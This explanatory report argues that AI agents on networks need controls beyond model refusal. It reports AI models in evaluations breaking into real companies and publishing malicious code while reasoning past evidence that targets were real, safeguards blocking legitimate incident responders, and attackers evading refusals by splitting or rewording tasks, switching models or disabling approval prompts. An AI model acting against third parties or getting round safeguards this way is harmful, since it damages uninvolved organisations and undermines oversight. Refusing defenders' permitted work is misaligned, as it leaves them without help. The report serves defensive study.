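# Defence in depth for AI agents on networks: why controls outside the model matter even when the model refuses

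## AI agents on networks and the layers of defence around them

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act over many steps. With the right tools, an agent can reset a customer's password, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it. Organisations now run agents that write and execute code, manage files and handle correspondence. Much of this work takes place on computer networks, where an agent can reach databases, mail systems and servers.

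An agent that can do useful work on a network can also do damage there. Developers train models for refusal, which is the model's own decision to decline a request or stop partway through a task. Organisations can add outside controls, which are limits that software or people enforce regardless of what the model decides. These controls govern which systems an agent can reach, which passwords and keys it holds, and where it can send data.

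In computer security, defence in depth means using several different safeguards for one security goal, so that if one fails, the others can still work. Government agencies now recommend it for AI agents. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. The agencies advise organisations to overlap several layers of control, never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and for now to use agents only on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

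### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four components of an agent: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. For an agent on a network, it helps to divide the environment into the credentials the agent holds and the network connection it uses.

The model takes in text and images and produces text. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes the harness as "the software scaffolding around a model". The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls that the model writes and returns the results. A tool is a program or service the agent can use, such as a mail search or a database query. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity and gives access to whatever that identity may use. The network connection determines which other machines the agent can exchange data with. Credentials and the network connection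 can matter as much as the choice of model. Anthropic points out that the same agent can reach different data on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

### One request, step by step

Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip. In a typical set-up, the harness first assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the employee's request, the photographed receipts and a description of each available tool. The model reads the hotel receipt and writes a structured message that names the expense tool and fills in the vendor, amount and category, but nothing has yet changed on any company system.

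The harness reads the message and applies its developers' rules, such as holding every claim above a hundred dollars until the employee confirms. It then passes the call to the tool, which connects to the expense server and presents a credential. The server checks the credential and whether that identity may file claims, then records or rejects the claim. The harness adds the server's reply to the text that the model sees, and the model writes its next step. If the server rejected the hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the model might write a request for the employee's permission to look up the expense policy before it tries again.

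This cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop. The model only proposes each action, which matters for security because the proposal must pass through the harness, the tool, the network and the server's own check before it changes anything on the server. Ordinary software can stop the action at any of these points.

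### Prompt injection

The loop is vulnerable because the employee's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey. Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that redirects the agent when it treats the text as an instruction. Anthropic describes an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds an email containing an instruction to forward recent messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, even though the user asked only for a search.

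Developers cannot simply forbid agents to take instructions from what they read. An agent has to learn how a tool works from its documentation, for example, so this outside text should change the agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an entry in a software project's list of issues. It discovers that the entry depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which most users would welcome. They distinguish a welcome adjustment from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

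They compare the problem to that of web browsers, which run code from strangers on almost every page. Browsers cope because they can usually tell which address a script came from and they confine it to a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. In their assessment, current agents have no dependable equivalent of either safeguard, because the source of an instruction is hard to establish and the separation between trusted and untrusted instructions depends largely on the model's training.

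### The stages of an intrusion

Security staff usually describe a break-in to a network as a series of stages. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK, which sorts methods by the attacker's goal at each point. The release that MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes has 15 such goals for enterprise networks. Four broad stages are enough to follow most thefts of data:

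- **Entry:** the attacker gets into the network.
- **Wider access:** the attacker gains higher permissions and moves from the first machine to others.
- **Collection:** the attacker gathers the data of interest.
- **Removal:** the attacker sends the data out of the network, which security staff call exfiltration.

An organisation's own agent already works inside the network with credentials the organisation gave it, so anyone who redirects it skips the entry stage and perhaps much of the next one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners liken a compromised agent to an insider threat, because an attacker can use its legitimate access to take data or disable defences while the agent appears to function normally.

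### Defence in depth

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology glossary lists several official definitions of *defense-in-depth*. The most concrete comes from a family of standards for industrial control systems and describes "multiple countermeasures in a layered or stepwise manner". It requires different kinds of layers, so that one technology catches the attacks that another misses.

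Defence in depth came from military strategy. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying it to networks, and the Department of Defense made it policy for its own systems. The NSA explained its reasoning in *Defense in Depth*, a short undated paper from about 2000 or soon after. Even the best security products have inherent weaknesses, so an adversary will eventually find one to exploit. The paper therefore recommends putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each presenting a different obstacle. An attacker who has to defeat all of them is more likely to be discovered and may find the attempt too expensive. The paper also recommends balancing protection against cost, performance and the needs of daily operation.

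The NSA also matched lines of defence to kinds of attacker. Against an attack over the network, the first line is the network boundary and the second is the protection on the computers behind it. Against insiders, the first line is physical and personnel security, and the second is access control with an audit trail. If a redirected agent resembles an insider, training a model to behave well corresponds roughly to vetting an employee, which the NSA did not treat as enough for people.

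The same paper recommends that organisations protect, detect and react. NIST (2024) uses a similar division in its Cybersecurity Framework, which includes Protect, Detect and Respond among its six functions. Prevention stops the harmful action, as when a database rejects a query. Detection finds an action that got through, for example by raising an alert when an account reads far more records than usual. Response limits the damage, for example by cancelling the credential, shutting down the agent or disconnecting a machine. The three depend on each other. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* describes layers as a way to slow an attack so that there is time to detect it and respond. An alert, in turn, helps only if someone acts on it. Agents make timely detection and response harder because, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, they can work faster than people can monitor them.

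*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government consultation on agent security widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. Christodorescu and colleagues identify one reason they need adapting. In a conventional system, engineers know where untrusted data ends and the program's decisions begin, so they can put a check at that boundary. An agent uses the same model to read untrusted data and compose actions, which makes it harder to decide where the check belongs.

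### A map of the layers

Several organisations have described the layers of defence around an agent. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* lists four: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and how the product is presented to users. A more detailed division suits agents on networks better.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it | Main function |
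|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Inclines the model to refuse harmful work and disregard injected instructions | Maker of the model | Prevention |
| Safety classifiers | Separate models flag or block dangerous requests and outputs | Provider of the model | Prevention, detection |
| Harness rules | Block certain tool calls or hold them for human approval | Developer of the agent | Prevention |
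| Permissions | Set which records, files and actions each identity may use | Organisation | Prevention |
| Credentials | Prove the agent's identity to other systems, and stop working when staff cancel them | Organisation | Prevention, response |
| Network limits | Restrict which machines and internet addresses the agent can reach | Organisation | Prevention |
| Monitoring | Records what the agent does and alerts staff to unusual activity | Organisation, and the provider for its own service | Detection |

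Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that model-level defences shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment restrict what it can reach. If a credential never enters the agent's sandbox, no careless user, inventive model or attacker can leak it from there. But these limits have to be built well, and Anthropic reports that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this kind of containment.

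Two rows of the table don't fall clearly on either side of that line. Safety classifiers are separate from the agent's model, but they are models too and will miss some cases. Harness rules can be written instructions or code, and the two are easy to confuse. A written instruction to ask before deleting anything works only if the model follows it, whereas code that intercepts every deletion works regardless. Microsoft argues that if the model decides when a person must approve an action, a malicious or ambiguous instruction can bypass the review. Its engineers would put the trigger in code. They also regard the application layer, which covers harness rules and permissions, as the decisive one because it is the only layer an agent's builders fully control. Microsoft offers no measurements of how much harm each layer prevents.

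### The organisation's agent and the outsider's agent

The available layers depend on whose agent it is. In the first setting, an organisation runs its own agent. Anthropic distinguishes three causes of harm here: a user may direct the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness; the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for; or an outside attacker may reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network, for example by prompt injection. In each case the organisation chose the model and what to connect it to, so it can use every layer in the table.

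In the second setting, an outsider uses an agent to attack the organisation. The attacker picks the model and writes the harness, so the target controls only its own permissions, credentials, network limits and monitoring. In October 2026 MITRE added one such attack, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, to its standard reference catalogue.

Researchers and officials tend to study the two settings separately. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) leaves people's misuse of AI, such as to write malware, to a separate literature. The US government also set aside the use of agents for cyberattacks when it sought advice through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk. The division makes sense for research but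 is less useful to a defender, who has to protect the same database from both kinds of agent.

### A support agent with 100,000 customer records

A hypothetical company runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks customers up in a database of 100,000 records and drafts replies, which an employee checks before sending. The agent runs on a server inside the company's network and holds one credential for the ticket system and another for the database. To answer an ordinary ticket, such as a complaint about a late delivery, it needs only one customer's record. Anyone who fills in the contact form can create a ticket, so strangers write part of what the model reads.

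The support agent might misread a ticket, retrieve the wrong customer's record and put that person's address in a draft. A ticket might contain a prompt injection that makes the agent gather records it has no reason to open. Or an outsider's agent might enter the network with an employee's stolen password and look for the same database without using the support agent at all.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case in which an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent relies on stored permission decisions when each request needs a fresh check, and weak separation between systems lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies attribute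 the damage to insecure design, static permissions and weak segmentation, and do not cite the model's willingness to comply as a factor.

Suppose the invented company carefully chooses a model that reliably refuses work it recognises as harmful. What do the other layers of defence add?

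## What a model's refusal depends on and what it leaves in place

A refusal, the model's own decision to decline or stop, can come at any point in a task. The support agent's model might decline at once when a ticket contains an unjustified request for records, or it might open forty of them before concluding that something is wrong and stopping. In both cases, the refusal is text that the model writes to explain itself instead of making a tool call, so the harness has nothing to run.

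Safeguards besides the model's refusal can also end a task, and the result may look the same to whoever sent the request. A classifier is a separate model, so it can block an agent whose own model would have continued. Some classifiers end the whole session, while others reject a single action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a classifier in the coding agent Claude Code that checks proposed actions before they run. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

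Ordinary software denies permissions by applying a fixed rule. If the support agent's database account has no right to export records, the database rejects the export even if the model treats the request as legitimate. An account ban applies to the customer, whose account the provider closes to prevent further use. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. Their owners had used its models for every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Banning them could not take back the answers the models had already given.

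There are four reasons not to rely on refusal alone, and all of them can apply even to a model that refuses nearly everything it should. The model decides whether to refuse based on the information available to it. It may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. A refusal withholds that model's help but doesn't remove any access, credentials or open connections. It also may not alert the organisation at risk.

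### A judgement made from what the model sees

A model's picture of its situation comes from its training and from whatever the harness passes to it. If that picture is false, the model can make a decision that would be reasonable only if the picture were true. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how this can happen in a badly configured set of tests. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems.

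The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet, because Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models had their normal safety training, but Anthropic had left off the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released models because it wanted to measure the models' own capabilities. With the network open and nobody watching in real time, there was little to restrain the models except their own judgement, and they were working from false information in the prompt.

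The three models behaved differently once their targets began to look real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target's. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

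Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the internet were real. It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The registry's own security system, a control outside the model, removed the package within about an hour.

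The newest of the three, an internal research model, lost contact with its intended target and scanned roughly 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, later identified the machine as unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' own dispositions. The models had received false information and mostly acted in line with it. Anthropic said only the newest model had behaved as Anthropic wanted, and even that model went further than it should have before stopping. But Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

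On 31 August, Anthropic revised its explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributing the incidents to alignment problems as well as poor operational security. It also acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By 9 September it had found a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic now concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. It also said it should not have used what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

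The September assessment includes experiments that test the premise more directly. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded runs and changed the text they were given. They returned the research model to the point where it had originally stopped and inserted a statement into its reasoning. The model stopped in none of the replays when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated, and in all of them when it was that the situation was real.

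Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made almost no difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays without the proof and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. So a sentence or two of context could determine whether the same model attacked or held back.

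One could object that the models had plenty of evidence but judged it badly, which better training could correct. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of cases. In another experiment, researchers added stronger evidence just before the model committed to publishing the package. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

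Some evidence supports this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Trouble can also occur without false information. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access, and its *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

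The objection is right that better judgement would help, but a model's refusal would still depend on context. Anthropic cautions that its newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, and in these tests it was. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice the test. An attacker can also lie to a model about the purpose of a task, and the model often cannot check independently. A closed network connection does not depend on the model's judgement or on what it believes about its situation. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

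A refusal also depends on the harness giving the model a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into an unrelated third party's system. When researchers gave the research model a working exit and told it that it would face no penalty for using it, the model quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Anthropic now also asks its evaluation partners to write boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as not to access the internet, instead of as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

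### Variation between attempts

The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging event in the July disclosure, but when Anthropic replayed the run from just before that decision, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it can refuse one time and comply another time when given the same input.

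Small failure rates add up over many attempts. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses 200 attempts in a row is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 87%. The table shows how that result changes with the assumptions. All figures are hypothetical and describe no actual model.

| Hypothetical assumptions | Chance that at least one attempt gets through |
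|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts, each with a 99% chance of refusal | 87% |
| 200 independent attempts, each with a 99.9% chance of refusal | 18% |
| 99% chance of refusal, but the provider bans the attacker after 10 attempts | 10% |
| 99% chance of refusal, and each refusal has a 1-in-10 chance of getting the attacker shut out for good | 9% |
| The same request 200 times, from a model that always answers it the same way and refuses 99% of such requests | 1% |

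Real attempts are not independent. The last row shows the extreme case, where the model either always refuses a particular request or never does, so repeating it gains the attacker nothing. Real models fall somewhere between that and the first row. Although the four Opus 4.7 runs were separate, they all mistook the same real company for the fictional one because they shared a prompt and a faulty set-up. A person can also reword a request after each refusal, and the model's reply may help them do it. The true chance over 200 attempts could therefore be well below 87% or above it, and it can't be calculated from a single refusal rate.

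Bans and monitoring lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. In the third row the model is no better at refusing than in the first, but the attacker gets fewer tries. That protection lasts only as long as the ban. Someone who opens 20 accounts in turn and makes ten attempts on each is back to an 87% chance of success, and someone who moves to another provider's model escapes the ban altogether. Monitoring can act sooner than a ban. The monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents watches for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human, so there may be no second attempt.

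Variation can also help the defender. A theft of data takes many steps, and a model that has even a small chance of stopping at each one may not reach the end. Anthropic says the research model would probably have stopped sooner or later if its decisions had been fairly independent. If, purely for illustration, the 5.5% applied to every stretch of ten actions, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 130 actions and a 90% chance within about 410.

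Anthropic does not know whether the decisions were independent, though, and another of its experiments suggests that they were not. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The other two models that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern. Once a model has begun a harmful course of action, it seems to become more likely to continue, which makes a late refusal less likely than the simple sum suggests.

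### Help withheld, access left open

In August 2025 attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building software. The Nx team reports that the attackers stole a token for publishing its packages and used it to release malicious versions. The team detected these versions because they lacked the signed proof of origin that genuine releases carry. But the public registry that distributes the packages did not block unsigned ones, so developers kept installing the malicious versions.

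The malware searched each developer's machine for secrets in two ways. Ordinary code collected access tokens and other credentials, then used the victim's GitHub account to post them on a public page. The malware also looked for AI coding assistants, turned off their requests for the developer's approval, and instructed them to list files that might be worth stealing.

Claude refused almost a quarter of the attacker's requests and Google's Gemini refused a smaller share, according to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz. The attacker reworded the request during the attack, and Wiz found that one of the new versions prompted refusals. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because, by default, the tool could read only the folder it was working in. This permission limit worked without the model having to judge whether the request was malicious.

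GitGuardian (2025), a company that tracks leaked credentials, found that the malware tried to use an AI tool on 366 systems but only 95 produced the requested list. It attributes many of the failures to refusals. Wiz's more detailed breakdown suggests that refusals caused fewer of them, since some assistants had run out of credit or had faulty log-in details. GitGuardian reports that a third of the affected machines had an AI tool, while Wiz puts the share at about half. Both companies report that some models explicitly or repeatedly declined to help.

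The theft still went ahead, and Wiz counts more than 2,000 verified secrets among the leaked data. GitGuardian counts 2,349 secrets, about half of which still worked when it checked. In the cases Wiz examined, the AI-assisted search produced about 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make private code public. In this second phase, Wiz found at least 480 compromised accounts and more than 6,700 exposed repositories (GitHub's project folders).

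When a model refused to look for a token, the token stayed on the disk, where a few lines of ordinary code could read it. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the public pages. The share fell to roughly 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

This premise is weakest when an attack cannot proceed without the model. The Nx attackers had ordinary code that worked, so they did not need the AI search. A less skilled attacker might have had nothing else, and a refusal could have ended the attempt. Even in the Nx case, each refusal kept some files out of the attackers' hands, and GitGuardian calls the refusals a valuable security control.

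The objection is even stronger for an organisation's own agent. An instruction hidden in a support ticket can reach the customer database only through the support agent, so the attack fails if the model refuses to follow it. But the agent's credential still gives access to all 100,000 records, so when the next ticket arrives, the outcome again depends on the model. A refusal can also come too late. Anthropic's research model had already broken into a company's application by the time it stopped, and stopping did not undo the break-in.

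### No alert to the organisation at risk

A refusal goes back to whoever made the request, which in the Nx attack was the malware on developers' machines. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the attack, and the vast majority said they first learned of it from Wiz. An assistant on one of their developers' machines could have recognised and declined a suspicious request without the security team finding out.

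Anthropic's evaluations show the same gap. The research model worked out that it had broken into a real company and stopped, but this triggered no alert, and Anthropic learned of the run only when it searched its records in July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed the activity. The fourth incident took place in January and went undiscovered until August.

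Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm that advises companies on such incidents, argues that the question most likely to matter afterwards is who knew and when. The party that caused the harm held the main record of what happened, and reviewed it only because of an unrelated event. The firm advises organisations to ask whether they could detect such an incident without that party notifying them, and whether they could use their own logs to tell an agent's actions from routine automated traffic.

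Providers can reduce this problem by turning suspicious behaviour into alerts, as Anthropic's new monitor does for the company's own tests. But these alerts go to the provider's staff. The organisation at risk hears about the behaviour only if the provider can identify and contact it, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organisations when it published its July disclosure. Some alerts also depend on what the model writes. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors over the research model's record, the monitor flagged the incident, but it probably would not have done so if the model had not noticed and described the harm.

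An organisation can make more use of refusals when the agent is its own. The company with the support desk could have its harness record every refusal and send it to security staff along with the ticket that caused it. Staff would then know that someone was trying to manipulate the agent, and they could look for other tickets from the same sender. The company cannot see refusals by an outsider's agent. If that agent's model refuses to help search for the customer database, the attacker finds out, and perhaps the model's provider does too, but the company may never know that anyone was looking.

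## When the attacker chooses the model

An outsider attacking the company that runs the support desk can use an agent built on any model. If that model refuses a step, the attacker has several ways to continue.

An attacker whose request is refused can ask a different provider's model, or download an open-weight model, whose maker has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run it. No provider can monitor or ban a model on the attacker's own machine, and safety training gives limited protection there. Forkast reports that in a May 2026 investigation involving the Financial Times, free software stripped the safeguards from major open-weight models within minutes. The attacker can also do the refused step by hand, or with ordinary code like the code the Nx attackers used. If the provider closes the attacker's account, the attacker can steal access to another customer's.

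Most public evidence on AI-assisted attacks comes from AI providers' reports on customers they caught. These reports clearly show that determined attackers get past refusals, but they are much weaker evidence of how often refusals work, because they seldom include people who gave up after being refused.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

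The operators built their own harness around Claude Code. It split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen credentials, and choosing which data to keep. In one example, the model took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the operator then reviewed the results in five to twenty minutes.

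Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work, but the attackers deliberately misled it about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The false picture in Anthropic's own evaluations, by contrast, was accidental.

Apart from the harness, the group relied mostly on open-source tools that professional security testers also use. The model sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic does not explain why it confirmed so few intrusions among 30 targets. Refusals, the targets' defences and the model's errors may all have contributed.

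### The 832 banned accounts

A single campaign is weak evidence of what is typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

About 67% of the 832 account holders had used Claude to develop malware, 65% to disguise files or code, and 56% to collect data from compromised machines. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one machine to others inside a network. Much of the help therefore came during preparation, when the eventual target has nothing to observe.

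The researchers also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The 54 actors who moved between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail about to identify techniques. They leave out attackers who used Claude more discreetly or used another model. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

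GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out for its harness, which let the model chain the stages of an attack together with little human input. The number of techniques is also a poor measure of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) puts the average at about 16 for the least skilled actors and 20 for the most skilled. A provider can withdraw its model from a group like GTG-1002, but the group keeps its harness and can try to connect it to a different model.

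### What attackers did after a refusal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one surveillance case, an Iranian actor used free accounts to develop spyware and fake log-in pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The actor then split the work into smaller, innocent-looking tasks across later sessions, where the safeguards worked less consistently, and ended up with spyware that could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

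In a case that Anthropic links to Chinese public security, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for official "control". Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units when they asked openly for profiling or propaganda, but it did not refuse many of their requests for surveillance software. Such requests can look much like any other programming job.

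Other actors automated the switch to a different model. A platform for life-science researchers, some of them at military institutes, served countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its developers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. They later added a test that failed if one of these requests reached Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. The requests concerned biology, but a cyberattacker's harness could redirect refused requests in the same way.

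Refusals did sometimes leave an actor with less help from the model than they wanted, even though the project continued. The operator of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims attributed to anonymous sources instead. In another biology case, classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models restricted a bird flu researcher to two of its weakest, which the company estimates gave only limited help.

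### What providers stopped, and when

Besides refusing requests, a provider can ban attackers and warn their victims. Within ten days of detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic had mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Its September report describes similar work against suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic banned their accounts and worked with governments, other companies and the victims to repair the damage. An organisation that a provider warns can cancel credentials it did not know had been stolen.

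Providers sometimes catch an operation before it reaches anyone. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The platform was still in the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that its operators had gone on to use more intrusive methods against real targets.

Providers often detect a network attack only after it has begun. The GTG-1002 operators were already running their campaign when its sustained activity exposed them. An attack can also move much faster than a provider's investigation. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ten-day response may protect later victims, but it comes too late for a company that loses its data within hours.

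A banned attacker also keeps whatever the model has already helped to build. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further design work, but it did not stop the platform, which runs on the service's own machines with local models.

Attackers who use stolen accounts are harder to ban. A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can cancel a stolen key, but this also cuts off a legitimate customer, and the attacker may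 have other keys. An organisation that leaves a key exposed can therefore help an attacker carry out an AI-assisted break-in elsewhere, even if it has never suffered one itself.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed to work out what an autonomous agent had done after breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI (2026) later identified the source of the intrusion as its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers.

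Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the responders first sent a log of more than 17,000 events to leading models for analysis through commercial services. The log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

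The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, while Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that leading US companies' proprietary models are dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the defender's account. In its own disclosure, the company is more measured, stating that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves.

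A guardrail that checks only the text of a request cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a defender, because the same malicious code may come from the person who wrote it or the person cleaning up after it. Loosening the rules for everyone would help both. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about advanced biology, where a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent, and argued for checking who the users are.

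Providers are applying this approach to cybersecurity through verified access, which relaxes some safeguards for people whose defensive role the provider has checked. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program by June 2026 and now divides it into three tiers. One tier, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply as individuals.

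Anthropic expanded the programme in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes building the company's models into products that security teams already use, which could spare some defenders from having to arrange access during an attack.

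Verified access helps most if an organisation obtains it before an incident. Even then, the provider decides what the model may do. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), argues in a post for the training organisation SANS that a process for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes, so verified accounts also need protection.

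### Weaknesses that recur and defences that held

Whichever model attackers use, they still need a way into the target. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. AI made familiar methods cheaper and faster, so one person could attack many organisations at once. The table lists some of the weaknesses that five of these operations exploited.

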